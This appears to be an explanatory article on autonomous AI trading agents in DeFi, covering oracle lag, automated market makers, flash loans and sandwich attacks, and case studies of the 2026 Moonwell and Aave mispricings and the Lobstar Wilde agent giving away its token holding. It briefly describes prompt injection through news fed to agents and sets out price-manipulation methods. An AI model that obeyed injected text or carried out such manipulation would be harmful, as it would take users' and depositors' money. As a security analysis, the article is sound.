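# Autonomous AI trading agents that act on DeFi data: safety and security

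## How trading agents read DeFi prices and submit transactions

Decentralized finance (DeFi) is a group of financial services, mainly trading and lending, that run on public blockchains without a bank or broker. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together and extend in batches called blocks. Each service consists of smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run as written when a transaction calls them. Anyone with a wallet can send such a transaction, and so can software that has the wallet's private key, the secret number that authorizes spending from it.

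For years, programmers have written fixed-rule bots, which submit transactions according to rules set in advance and do much of the routine work of DeFi lending. Trading agents are newer. They use a large language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to text, to choose transactions, which other software executes without a person approving each one. Bots and agents read the same prices and write to the same ledger, but they fail in different ways, and some of the best-documented losses involved only bots.

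### From prompt to settled trade

Suppose an agent manages a wallet holding 200,000 USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, and has to decide whether to buy ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes how ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building such agents, handles this kind of decision. Components called providers collect wallet balances, price feeds and the conversation so far, and add them to the model's prompt. The model then picks from a list of actions, which may include a token swap. Afterwards, components called evaluators update the memory used in later prompts. An ElizaOS agent can trade only if it has an optional trading plugin.

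The prompt is the model's only source of information about the market, and it can contain more than numbers. Blockchain agents also take in financial news and market trends, according to *SoK*, a survey of their security by Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025). This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text where the model will read it and the model treats it as an instruction. Developers can put checks between the model's choice and its execution. According to the survey, ElizaOS can score a proposed operation for risk and block it if the score falls below a threshold the developer sets.

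If the model outputs an instruction to swap all 200,000 USDC for ether, ordinary code turns it into a transaction that specifies a contract address, the function to call and the amounts, then signs it with the private key. The computers that maintain the blockchain check that the signature is valid and that the wallet can pay. They cannot check whether the trade is sensible or whether the wallet's owner wanted it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes signing power as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has the key controls the money, as with cash.

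The signed transaction waits in a queue until a block producer puts it into a block, and then the contracts it calls run step by step. If a step fails, the blockchain usually reverts the whole transaction, and the sender loses only the fee. If every step succeeds and the block becomes final, no one can reverse the transaction. The sender can then recover money sent by mistake only if the recipient chooses to return it in a new transaction.

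Systems vary widely in how much they require a person to do. Algithami describes a range from read-only analysis, through software that drafts a transaction for someone to sign, to agents that sign on their own. A system that waits for a signature on every trade is not a trading agent as the term is used here. This excludes TrueNorth, one of the projects that Yu and colleagues examined, because the user has to approve the trades it suggests, even though it can help carry them out.

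A fixed-rule bot signs and settles transactions in the same way, but it follows coded rules instead of using a model. For example, it might repay part of any loan whose collateral has dropped below a set value. It does the same thing every time it receives the same inputs, whereas a language model's output can differ between runs on identical inputs, as Algithami notes. The bot also can't mistake a stranger's message for an instruction, because it has no way to take instructions from messages. But it applies its rules to a wrong number exactly as it would to a right one. An AI agent might in principle reject an absurd price, though whether current models do so needs to be tested.

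Automated trading was already fast before language models. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) points to a long literature on how it changed liquidity and volatility in conventional markets, and says agents are new because they gather information, interpret it and choose an action as well as execute it. The ledger does not show which kind of software made a trade. Yu and colleagues could see what a wallet had done but could not tell whether a model had initiated the trade or a person had signed it by hand.

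### Where the price comes from

A smart contract cannot fetch information from outside its blockchain, so a service called an oracle has to bring prices in. The series of prices an oracle publishes for one asset is a price feed. Chainlink runs the feeds that Aave, a large lending service, uses to value collateral. Several independent computers in Chainlink's network collect prices from many sources, and the network publishes a combined figure, typically the median.

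A push-based oracle writes a new price to the blockchain only when certain conditions are met. Chainlink's *Push vs. Pull-Based Oracles* gives an example of the usual rule, in which the oracle updates when the market has moved 0.5% since the last update or when ten minutes have passed. The percentage is the feed's deviation threshold, and the timer is its heartbeat. If the last published price of ether was 2,000 and the market price is now 2,009, the move is 0.45%, so the feed stays at 2,000 until the timer runs out or the move reaches 0.5%. Until then, every contract and agent that reads the feed gets a slightly old price, even though the feed is working as designed.

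The size of the gap depends on the feed. Among the first ten Ethereum feeds in Chainlink's *Data Feeds*, a public list of 990 feeds, the thresholds range from 0.25% to 2%. With a 2% threshold, the market price could be anywhere between 1,960 and 2,040 when the published price is 2,000. Some heartbeats last several hours, and a congested network can delay an update that is already due. The operator can also change the settings. In April 2026, Chainlink announced lower thresholds and shorter heartbeats for nine feeds on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, including those for bitcoin and ether.

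Chainlink advises developers to check each price's timestamp against their own age limit and to pause, or switch to another mode of operation, when the price is too old. Developers also have to decide which prices are plausible, since most feeds no longer use the minimum and maximum values in their contracts. A bot's programmer writes these checks into its trading rule, but an agent's developer has to put them in the code that fills the prompt or the code that executes the trade. Otherwise the model gets a price without its age, and nothing stops a trade based on a stale or implausible price.

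Errors can also add up when a price depends on more than one feed. For example, to price a token that represents ether locked up to earn a return, an application may multiply the token's exchange rate with ether by the dollar price of ether. If each feed can lag by 0.5%, the result can be off by about 1%. Bots acted on much larger price errors at the lending services Moonwell and Aave in 2026.

Chainlink's standard feeds are push feeds, which the oracle network publishes itself. Pyth, another oracle, provides prices on demand. As Pyth's *Why Update Prices* explains, the caller fetches a fresh price from Pyth's service, passes it to the contract and pays a small fee, and the contract puts that price on the blockchain before reading it. The contract can also set a maximum age for the price. If the price is older than that, the read fails and the transaction reverts. Lending services tend to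 prefer push feeds because liquidations need a price that is always available. On-demand prices suit derivatives exchanges, where a price even a few seconds old gives one side of the trade an advantage. An on-demand feed replaces a push feed's unannounced lag with an explicit age limit, but it doesn't protect against a price that is recent but wrong.

### How a trade moves the price

Many DeFi prices come from automated market makers rather than oracle networks. An automated market maker is a smart contract that trades from a pool of two or more tokens at a price set by a formula. The classic formula is x × y = k, where x and y are the amounts of each token in a two-token pool and k must stay constant during a trade, ignoring fees.

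If a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, then k is 2,000,000,000, and the price for a very small trade is the ratio of the two amounts, 2,000 USDC per ETH. When the agent from the example above pays in its 200,000 USDC, the pool holds 2,200,000 USDC, so its ETH must fall to 2,000,000,000 ÷ 2,200,000, or 909.1. The agent receives the other 90.9 ETH at an average price of 2,200 USDC. The pool's new price is 2,200,000 ÷ 909.1, or 2,420 USDC per ETH.

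The agent saw a price of 2,000 USDC but paid an average of 2,200 USDC. This difference between the quoted price and the price obtained is called slippage, and it results from the size of the order. If a buyer pays in an amount of USDC equal to a fraction f of the USDC already in the pool, the average price paid is the old price times (1 + f), and the pool's price afterwards is the old price times (1 + f)².

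| USDC paid in | ETH received | Average price | Pool price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 9.9 | 2,020 | 2,040 |
| 200,000 | 90.9 | 2,200 | 2,420 |
| 1,000,000 | 333.3 | 3,000 | 4,500 |

An agent that reads only the quoted price, and not the depth of the pool, cannot work out what a large order will cost. The buyer's order moved the pool's price to 2,420, shown in the last column, and any contract or agent that takes its price from this pool will now read that number.

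Producing it can be cheap. If the buyer sells the 90.9 ETH back before anyone else trades, the formula returns the full 200,000 USDC, so the only cost is fees. But if arbitrageurs (traders who profit from closing gaps between markets) trade first, they will sell ether into the pool until its price is back at 2,000. The buyer is then left with 90.9 ETH worth 181,818 USDC, a loss of 18,182 USDC.

Uniswap, the exchange that popularised this design, built a defence on that cost. Uniswap's *Oracles* describes how each pool in the exchange's second version measures its price before the first trade in a block, so pushing the price up and back down within one block does not affect the measurement. The contract multiplies each measured price by the number of seconds it lasted and adds the result to a running total. Anyone can calculate a time-weighted average price by reading the total at two moments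 and dividing the difference by the number of seconds between them.

Averaging dilutes a brief distortion. If ether trades at 2,000 for ten minutes except for one twelve-second block at 2,420, the ten-minute average is 2,008.4. An attacker could raise the average by 5% by holding the price 5% too high in every block, but would lose money to arbitrageurs each time. Uniswap estimates that the cost grows roughly in line with both the pool's depth and the length of the window. *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) disputes this estimate for averages that use the arithmetic mean, as Uniswap's second version does, and describes a single-block attack that costs less in the same setting. An arithmetic mean gives an extreme reading its full weight, so one block at 7,000 would lift the same ten-minute average to 2,100.

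Average prices lag behind the market. If ether really falls from 2,000 to 1,600 in a moment, a ten-minute average is still 1,800 five minutes later. A lender that relies on the average will overvalue collateral during a crash, when accuracy matters most.

### Liquidations, flash loans and the queue

A wrong price does its damage fastest in lending. DeFi lenders mostly do not know their borrowers' identities, so they require collateral worth more than the loan. Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ETH priced at 2,000 USDC each and borrows 15,000 USDC, and the contract allows debt of up to 80% of the collateral's value. If the published price falls below 1,875 USDC, the loan breaches that limit and the contract permits liquidation, the forced sale of the collateral. A liquidator, usually a fixed-rule bot, repays part of the loan and takes ether at a discount. The discount goes to whoever acts first,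 so operators build their bots to act at once. If the price reaches 1,400 USDC before anyone has acted, the collateral is worth 14,000 USDC against a debt of 15,000. The 1,000 USDC shortfall is bad debt, which falls on the lending service or its depositors.

A feed that wrongly shows 1,400 triggers the same sales. The borrower loses collateral on a sound loan, and the liquidator still profits. If the feed shows too high a price instead, people can borrow more than their collateral is worth.

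Manipulating a price takes capital, which an attacker can borrow through a flash loan. This is a loan without collateral that the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction reverts, including the loan, so the lender bears no credit risk and can lend very large sums to anyone. The Uniswap v2 white paper describes a similar mechanism, the flash swap, in which a trader receives tokens, uses them elsewhere and pays for them later in the same transaction. In one transaction, an attacker can borrow a million dollars, distort a pool's price, exploit a contract that reads the pool's current price, restore the pool and repay the loan.

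Agents can also lose money because the queue of pending transactions is public on many blockchains. Algithami lists front-running, in which a trader sees a pending order and gets ahead of it, among the main reasons for treating blockchains as hostile environments for agents. In the pool above, a trader who sees the agent's order for 200,000 USDC can first buy ETH with 100,000 USDC. The agent then receives only 82.8 ETH, at an average price of 2,415 USDC, and the trader sells at the raised price for a profit of about 19,400 USDC before fees. Traders call this a sandwich attack. The agent's software can prevent it by writing a minimum into the transaction, say 90 ETH, below which the swap reverts. If the model picks the minimum, the protection depends on how well it chooses.

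### What is at stake, and how much agents hold

Four questions bring out what matters when automated trading goes wrong:

- **Speed:** how long does it take for a wrong input to become a settled loss?
- **Capital exposed:** how much money can the software move, or cause others to lose, before someone stops it?
- **Human oversight:** does a person approve trades, watch them as they happen, or find out afterwards?
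- **Loss bound:** what is the largest loss possible under stated limits and stated assumptions?

The agent with 200,000 USDC and an unrestricted key can lose at most its whole wallet, provided it cannot borrow. Hard limits can lower this maximum loss, and some wallets offer them. A hard limit is a restriction that a contract or other software outside the model enforces regardless of what the model outputs.

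The capital exposed across the sector is harder to establish than the capital exposed in one wallet. The best traceable evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who began with some 1,900 crypto projects labeled as AI, found 1,035 that presented themselves as AI systems for DeFi investment, and picked ten to study closely. Only three of the ten actively traded pooled funds. Five had public figures for assets under management on 30 November 2025, totaling about $7.1 million. Giza, which moves users' deposits between DeFi services in search of yield, accounted for $6.9 million. The best-known trading agent, Eliza, held $138,957. Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models traded the organizer's money, held $42,400.

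Holdings had once been larger. Eliza's treasury peaked at $22.96 million, and the peaks of the ten treasuries in a second, overlapping sample add up to $27.2 million. Even these sums overstate what the agents could have sold their holdings for, because the treasuries consisted largely of small, thinly traded tokens whose prices would have fallen in a large sale. The billions of dollars cited in news about the sector are the market value of tokens that the projects issued, not the agents' holdings. Eliza's token peaked at a market value of $2.7 billion, more than a hundred times its treasury's peak.

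The researchers chose the sample for variety and do not claim that it represents the sector. Two of the three work at Pantera Capital, which invests in crypto projects, and the figures are almost a year old. The researchers could not confirm that any of the wallets traded autonomously. Developers they interviewed at ElizaOS and at Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching agents, said that truly autonomous execution was rare. Autonomous trading does happen, though. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) reports on a 21-day tournament in which language models traded their users' money.

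Counts of agents are much larger, but they are a poor measure of capital. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 386,665 agent identities in a public registry in August 2026, but anyone can register an identity and leave it idle. The researchers also traced 605 wallets linked to identities that advertise tools for other software. Of the 87,359 transactions these wallets sent between January and the start of August, 15% were trades on decentralized exchanges and 0.43% were calls to lending contracts. More than half of the transactions could not be classified, so both shares could be too low. Where the registry listed no separate wallet for an agent, the researchers used the owner's address, so some of the activity may be a person's.

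Payment counts are even weaker evidence. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million payments made on the blockchain Base through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for data and online services. In 21% of them, the money returned to the same wallet or circulated in a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked addresses. Anyone could generate as many payments for about $356,000 in transaction fees. These payments are purchases, not trades, but the same objection applies to the totals of "active agents" that vendors publish on their blogs, which rarely come with wallet addresses that outsiders could check. No traceable figure was found for the capital that trading agents control across DeFi.

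## Moonwell and Aave, 2026: bots act on a wrong price

In February and March 2026, the lending services Moonwell and Aave each mispriced a token, and liquidation bots acting on the wrong prices began causing settled losses within the same block as each error. Moonwell's price was more than 99.9% too low, while Aave's was less than 3% too low. Accounts of both incidents describe fixed-rule bots and other automated systems, not language models choosing trades. A language model helped write code at Moonwell, but no account attributes the loss to a trading agent.

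### A missing multiplication at Moonwell

Moonwell is a lending service on Base and several other blockchains, and holders of its token vote on changes to its contracts. At 18:01 UTC on 15 February, a change they had approved switched Moonwell's markets to new Chainlink contracts that would let the service keep part of the profit traders make from price updates. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous article on a site about DeFi losses, describes the change as a routine upgrade with one wrong setting.

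The setting concerned cbETH, the exchange Coinbase's token for ether locked up to earn rewards. By February, accumulated rewards had made each cbETH worth about 1.12 ETH. Its dollar price is that rate times the price of ether, which was then about $1,964 if cbETH was worth $2,200:

cbETH price = cbETH/ETH rate × ETH/USD price = 1.12 × $1,964 ≈ $2,200

The new configuration left out the multiplication and published the rate itself, 1.12, as a price in dollars.

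Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and owed 10,000 USDC. At the published price, the collateral was worth only $11.20. A liquidator could repay about $11 of the debt and take all ten tokens. The borrower would keep the 10,000 USDC but lose collateral worth more than twice as much, and Moonwell would have an unsecured loan of almost 10,000 USDC.

Bots began liquidating such loans in the same block as the change. Liquidators took 1,096.317 cbETH in total, worth roughly $2.4 million. At the wrong price of $1.12 each, those tokens came to about $1,230, so the liquidators are very unlikely to have repaid more debt than that.

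Other users exploited the wrong price by borrowing large amounts of cbETH against small deposits, which was possible because cbETH was priced at almost nothing. If Moonwell lent up to 80% of a deposit's value, a user could deposit $100 of sound collateral and borrow 71 cbETH, worth about $157,000, with no reason to repay it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that both bots and people took advantage of the error.

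Moonwell ended up with $1,779,044.83 of bad debt in eleven assets. Rekt attributes $1,033,393 of it (58%) to unpaid loans of cbETH, $478,998 to ether and $232,584 to USDC. The cbETH debt presumably comes mostly from people who borrowed the token at the false price. If so, the liquidation bots acted first but caused less than half of the bad debt.

The plausibility check had to be in Moonwell's contracts or in the process for changing them. A check in the liquidators' code would have protected no one, because their operators profited from the error.

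### Four minutes to notice, days to correct

Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, spotted the wrong price and cut the cap on cbETH borrowing to 0.01 within four minutes. This stopped new cbETH loans but did not protect existing borrowers, because a liquidation takes collateral that is already in the contract.

Moonwell had to correct the feed to stop the liquidations. According to its post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a correction required "a five-day governance voting and timelock period, which could not be bypassed." A timelock is a compulsory wait between the approval of a change and its execution. It gives users time to object to a harmful proposal or withdraw their money, but it delays repairs for just as long. CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) describes the mispricing as brief, but Moonwell's recovery plan includes liquidations up to 18 February.

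According to a summary by The Cryptonomist (2026), the plan lists net losses of $2.68 million for about 181 borrowers. That is more than the seized tokens were worth at $2,200 each, so Moonwell may have used a higher price or counted other losses. The figure also can't simply be added to the bad debt, because a borrower who loses collateral but never repays the loan has shifted part of the loss to the lender. Borrowers would immediately share about $310,000 from a treasury. The remaining $2.37 million, approximately, would come from future fees and oracle revenue over twelve months, according to a report carried by the exchange MEXC. Moonwell's token holders still had to approve the plan.

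Moonwell had two other oracle failures in the previous six months, and Protos puts the bad debt from all three at more than $7 million. In November 2025, a feed valued one wrsETH, another token that represents locked-up ether, at 1,649,934 ETH. An attacker borrowed against wrsETH at that price and left $3.7 million of bad debt. A simple range check would have rejected both the wrsETH price and February's $1.12.

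### What AI contributed to the Moonwell error

A Moonwell developer submitted the February code with a note naming Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, as co-author. For that reason, the OECD lists the case in its public monitor of AI incidents as *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026). The entry's machine-written summary attributes the faulty code to the model but does not attribute any of the trading to AI.

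The evidence for even that attribution is weak. Rekt's list of Claude's contributions to the commit contains small repairs, such as handling negative prices and removing an unused import, but not the choice of the cbETH feed. Rekt still concludes that "the AI made the error," which goes further than its list supports. A co-author line shows that the model worked on the change, but it does not show that the model wrote the faulty setting.

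One of the model's repairs was a check that the price is greater than zero, which 1.12 passes. GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding tool, reviewed the four changed files and left four comments, none about the missing multiplication. Human reviewers then approved the code, and token holders cast 99.1% of their votes in favor. Mikko Ohtamaa of the software company Trading Strategy argued afterwards that automated tests should catch this kind of error whether a person or a model wrote the code. He said Moonwell had tests, but none that checked whether a price was sensible.

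The change had plenty of human oversight before it took effect, but the reviewers needed to see the price the new feed would report. If they had run the change on a copy of the blockchain and read the cbETH price, they would have seen $1.12.

### Aave's price cap

A month later, software at Aave changed the price of wstETH, another token that represents ether earning rewards. No one had to approve the new values. Aave prices wstETH the same way as cbETH, using the dollar price of ether and an exchange rate, which is the amount of staked ether that one wstETH represents. It treats staked ether as equal in value to ordinary ether.

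Staking rewards raise the exchange rate slowly. If someone could make it jump, they could deposit wstETH at an inflated value and borrow more than it was worth. BGD Labs, a company that developed much of Aave's code, proposed a ceiling on the rate to guard against this in the original proposal, *Correlated-asset price oracle*. In the discussion that followed, a researcher warned that a single private key controlled the rate of one such token, sAVAX, and that whoever held the key could take more than $150 million from Aave's depositors.

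The price cap, known as CAPO, starts from a stored exchange rate and allows it to grow at a fixed pace:

maxRatio = snapshotRatio + growthPerSec × (blockTimestamp − snapshotTimestamp)

snapshotRatio is the stored rate, snapshotTimestamp is the time of that rate, and blockTimestamp is the current time. The contract uses the lower of the live exchange rate and the cap, maxRatio. Normally the live rate is lower, so the cap has no effect.

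The stored rate needs regular updates. BGD Labs warned that the contract could otherwise underprice a token, and suggested an update every month or two. The proposal left these updates to votes at first, because letting anyone else make them would require extra validation. By March 2026, the stored rate for wstETH on Ethereum had not changed for over a year, according to Chaos Labs, a company that managed risk for Aave. It may have been closer to two years, since the stored rate on Aave's Polygon market was almost identical and dated from February 2024.

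*Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, a Chaos Labs proposal from July 2025, had suggested automating the job. LlamaRisk, another risk adviser to Aave, supported the idea in the same discussion because it would save frequent manual work and keep the stored rates up to date. Aave's token holders approved it. The new system, called a Risk Agent, received its permissions on 10 March 2026 and sent its first update about two hours later.

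The word "agent" is misleading here. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *Chaos Risk Agents* describes small smart contracts that check recommended values against delays and numerical limits before passing them to Aave. Chaos Labs' own software calculates those values from market data. That software is closed to outside inspection, but nothing in the published descriptions involves a language model.

### Two valid settings and a wrong price

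Chaos Labs' software tried to store the exchange rate from seven days earlier, about 1.2282, but the contract allowed the stored rate to rise by at most 3% every three days. According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*, the previous stored rate was 1.1572, so the update could store at most 1.1572 × 1.03, or 1.1919.

No comparable limit applied to the timestamp, so the update set it to seven days earlier, as planned. The contract then treated 1.1919 as the rate from a week earlier, when the true figure was 1.2282. A week of permitted growth added only about 0.002, which put the cap at roughly 1.1939. The contract used the cap because it was lower than the live rate of about 1.2288, and so underpriced wstETH by about 2.85%.

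The error came from pairing a partly updated rate with a fully updated timestamp. With the intended pair of values, the cap would have been about 1.230, just above the live rate. A stored rate of 1.1919 could also have worked with an older timestamp. At 0.002 a week, the cap needed roughly 18 weeks to grow from 1.1919 to the live rate, but the timestamp allowed for only one week of growth. The 3% limit alone would have delayed reaching the target, since even two full steps would have raised the stored rate only to 1.2277.

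The March update met all of the contract's conditions for a new pair of values, which LlamaRisk (2026) listed in a later proposal. The timestamp must be newer than the stored one, older than a minimum delay and no more than 180 days old. The rate must be above zero and no higher than the live rate. None of these conditions compares the resulting cap with the live rate.

The dollar price of ether was correct throughout. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) gives Aave's prices one block before the update and immediately after it. Ether stayed at $2,062.71, while wstETH fell from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77.

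### How a small error triggered liquidations

An error of less than 3% matters only to borrowers who are very close to liquidation, and Aave had many of them. A common strategy is to deposit wstETH, borrow ether, buy more wstETH and repeat, earning staking rewards on a position much larger than the original stake. Aave allows high debt against wstETH in these loans because the prices of wstETH and ether normally move together.

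Aave measures a loan's margin by its health factor:

health factor = wstETH deposited × exchange rate × liquidation threshold ÷ ETH owed

The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that the debt may reach. When the health factor falls below 1, anyone can liquidate the loan. Take a borrower with 100 wstETH, a threshold of 95% and a debt of 115 ETH:

- At 1.228 ETH per wstETH, the health factor is 100 × 1.228 × 0.95 ÷ 115 = 1.014, and the loan is safe.
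- At 1.1939 ETH per wstETH, it is 100 × 1.1939 × 0.95 ÷ 115 = 0.986, and a liquidator can act.

If a liquidator repays half of the debt, 57.5 ETH, they receive wstETH worth that amount at the reported rate, plus a 1% bonus. This comes to 57.5 × 1.01 ÷ 1.1939, or 48.64 wstETH, which is actually worth 59.73 ETH. The liquidator gains 2.23 ETH before fees, about three-quarters of it from the wrong rate and the rest from the bonus. The borrower's stake (collateral minus debt) falls from 7.8 ETH to 5.57 ETH, a 29% loss after a price error of less than 3%.

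On 10 March, the first liquidations took place in the same block as the update, at about 11:46 UTC. Within two minutes, liquidators had carried out 47 liquidations, 20 on Aave's Core market and 27 on its Prime market, affecting 34 accounts and 10,938 wstETH. LlamaRisk found that all the liquidated loans had health factors above 1 in the block before the update, so the false price alone made them eligible for liquidation. Aave had no bad debt because the collateral was still worth more than the loans.

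The bots could act this quickly because the update was public in the queue of pending transactions before it took effect. The software of a searcher (a trader who looks for profit in that queue) found the update and placed a liquidation directly behind it.

People noticed the error within minutes but took hours to correct the price. Chaos Labs confirmed at 13:13 UTC that it had paused all updates of this kind, and at 14:11 that it had found the cause. Aave's risk stewards, a small committee that can change certain settings without a full vote, restored the correct price at 15:53:59, four hours and eight minutes after the error began. Aave's repair was much faster than Moonwell's, but the liquidations had ended just over four hours before it. A faster correction would have helped Moonwell's borrowers, but helping Aave's would have required stopping the update before it ran.

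### Refunds, and why the totals differ

Chaos Labs reported that liquidators took about 499 ETH, with about 116 ETH from bonuses and about 382 ETH from the wrong price. Borrowers lost slightly more because Aave also collected 13 ETH of the bonuses as fees. *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026), a proposal by TokenLogic, a company that manages finances for Aave, therefore asked for a refund of about 513 ETH, including 1 ETH as goodwill.

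Aave recovered about 141 ETH through the auction in which the searcher had bought the place behind the update. By default, the auction returned 90% of the bid to the sender of the transaction that created the opportunity, in this case a Chainlink node that had submitted the faulty update. Together with the fees and 41.62 ETH that BGD Labs later negotiated from a searcher, the recovered ETH reduced the expected cost to Aave's treasury to 316.94 ETH.

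One participant in the discussion supported the refund but wanted the responsible company to reimburse the treasury. This person argued that companies have little financial reason to test their work thoroughly if they never pay for their mistakes.

Press reports gave very different totals. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) said in its summary that 34 accounts had lost a combined $26 million. Cointelegraph reported $27.1 million in liquidated positions, MEXC published *How an Aave oracle failure triggered $21.7M in liquidations* (2026), and Live Bitcoin News reported a windfall of about $700,000. Most of the differences arise because the totals measure different things and are not always labeled correctly.

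| Total | Given by | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|---|
| $26.6 million | LlamaRisk | Debt that liquidators repaid, both markets |
| $27.6 million | LlamaRisk | Collateral they took, both markets |
| $27.1 million | Cointelegraph | The same collateral at a slightly different price |
| $21.7 million | MEXC | Collateral they took on the Core market alone |
| $1.03 million | LlamaRisk | Borrowers' loss before refunds |
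| $700,000 | Live Bitcoin News | 345 ETH, roughly what liquidators kept after the first recoveries |

The 34 accounts lost about $1.03 million, not $26 million, because a liquidator who takes collateral also repays debt, and the borrower loses only the difference. That loss was 4% of the debt repaid. Chaos Labs reports 382 ETH of excess collateral, while LlamaRisk's figure converts to about 369 ETH. Valuing the extra tokens at the depressed price would explain most of the gap.

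### A rare edge case or a predictable fault

Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk agree on the arithmetic but not on what it implies. Answering questions below its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the system's operator but called the failure a narrow edge case. The wstETH rate normally changes by 0.06% to 0.08% a week, far less than the 3% limit. This update needed a 6.1% jump only because the stored rate was so old. The company said the design was sound and that the cap had worked for about two years without underpricing a token.

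LlamaRisk replied in the *Post-Mortem* discussion that the fault was deterministic and reproducible. The 3% limit was a fixed, public property of the contract, and the software that calculated the update should have respected it. A simulation would have exposed the problem before the update ran. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a private copy of the blockchain in its current state, which developers call a fork.
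2. Apply the proposed update to the copy.
3. Call isCapped(), a function that reports whether the cap is now overriding the live rate.
4. Reject the update if the answer is unexpectedly yes.

In this case isCapped() would have returned true. A simpler test, which needs no copy, is to compare the new cap, 1.1939, with the live rate, 1.2288. The error depended on stored values and the contract's own formula, which the simulation would have reproduced exactly. Simulation cannot catch every fault, since prices and balances may change between the test and the real transaction.

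LlamaRisk also wanted reviewers to find a limit on possible losses by working out the worst update an automated system could make within its limits before giving it any authority. Checking each of Aave's limits separately would not have shown how large the loss could be, because the harm came from their combination.

The evidence favors LlamaRisk on whether the fault was foreseeable. wstETH was not the only asset at Aave with an old stored rate. LlamaRisk's late-April proposal lists 21 caps that needed updating, 16 of which had stored rates more than a year old. LlamaRisk selected those caps because they had drifted, so they do not represent all of Aave's caps. For rETH and cbETH on the Core market, the proposed stored rates were 5.7% and 6.0% above the old ones, so the same update method would have hit the 3% limit there too and might well have repeated the fault.

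LlamaRisk was not neutral. It had supported the automation before launch, it wanted the right to approve updates, and it later took over much of Chaos Labs' work and asked for a larger budget. Its technical argument still holds, since anyone can check it against the published numbers.

### Whether a circuit breaker would weaken the cap

A forum participant suggested a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations when the cap pushed a price down abnormally. Chaos Labs objected that the cap must be able to push the price below the live rate, because that is how it blocks manipulation.

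Suppose an attacker inflates the live rate from 1.2288 to 1.50 while the cap stands at 1.230. The contract correctly uses 1.230, which is 18% below the live rate. The cap exists to stop this kind of attack, but the attack would also trigger a circuit breaker that reacted to any large gap between the two rates. If the breaker then ignored the cap, the attacker could borrow at the inflated rate. If it only paused liquidations, unsafe loans would remain open, and Aave could end up with bad debt if the market fell.

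The objection is much weaker against a check on the cap's own settings. On 10 March the live rate barely moved while the cap dropped below it. A contract could reject any update that would lower the price Aave already uses, and the cap would still block a sudden rise in the live rate. An attacker who inflated the live rate during an update might cause a badly designed check to delay the update, but the old cap would remain in force. Chaos Labs itself planned a similar check in its software, which would require every new cap to exceed the live rate by a margin. It was also discussing further contract-level protection with BGD Labs.

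Protection against false low prices had come up when BGD Labs first proposed the cap, but BGD Labs left it for a later version so that it could release the cap sooner. In the same discussion, Chaos Labs and Gauntlet, another risk adviser, pointed out that any price floor would have to allow for the real losses that occur when a network penalizes operators who break its rules.

### What Aave changed afterwards

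On the day of the error, the stewards cut the limit on borrowing wstETH to one token while they repaired the price. ACI and Chaos Labs' *Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* (2026) proposed restoring the normal limits four days later. Chaos Labs also announced that its software would in future choose a timestamp to match the rate the contract allowed.

Then Chaos Labs left Aave. In an update to *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026), LlamaRisk reported that Chaos Labs' automated systems had published nothing since 8 April and that people would now update the caps. Changes through the risk stewards now need signatures from both LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, the company that develops Aave. They previously needed signatures from both BGD Labs and Chaos Labs, but the automated updates bypassed that step.

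Manual approval can leave stored rates out of date, the problem that automation was meant to solve. When no one updates a stored rate, the cap keeps growing at its permitted pace and drifts away from the real rate. By 28 April, the cap for sUSDe, a dollar-linked token that earns a return, was 52% above the live rate on Aave's Ethereum markets. An attacker who inflated the rate to that cap could borrow far more than the collateral was worth. LlamaRisk proposed new stored rates, each with the timestamp at which the contract had reported that rate, which rules out the mismatch of 10 March.

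LlamaRisk also plans to automate the work again. Its proposal, published on the governance site Goverland, includes a new system for checking the caps, with software that Aave's token holders would control. The conditions it listed in April for accepting a new stored rate still did not include comparing the resulting cap with the live rate.

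## Lobstar Wilde, February 2026: an agent misjudges its own balance

On 22 February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of a token because it misinterpreted its own wallet balance. The agent had just bought about $300 of the token to give away, and it treated the whole balance as that purchase. The wallet held about 52 million tokens, nearly all from an earlier gift. The balance the agent read was correct, unlike the prices that fixed-rule bots acted on at Moonwell and Aave.

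Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who built and ran the agent, published the fullest account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash.

### How the wallet came to hold 52 million tokens

Pash ran the agent on OpenClaw, software that connects a language model to tools and accounts. For weeks he let it talk only to him and gave it no money. On 20 February, he gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, as well as access to trading services and an account on the social network X. It could buy, sell and send tokens without his approval. ForkLog (2026) reports that Pash told the agent to turn the money into $1 million. In his retrospective, he says he told it to be itself and have fun.

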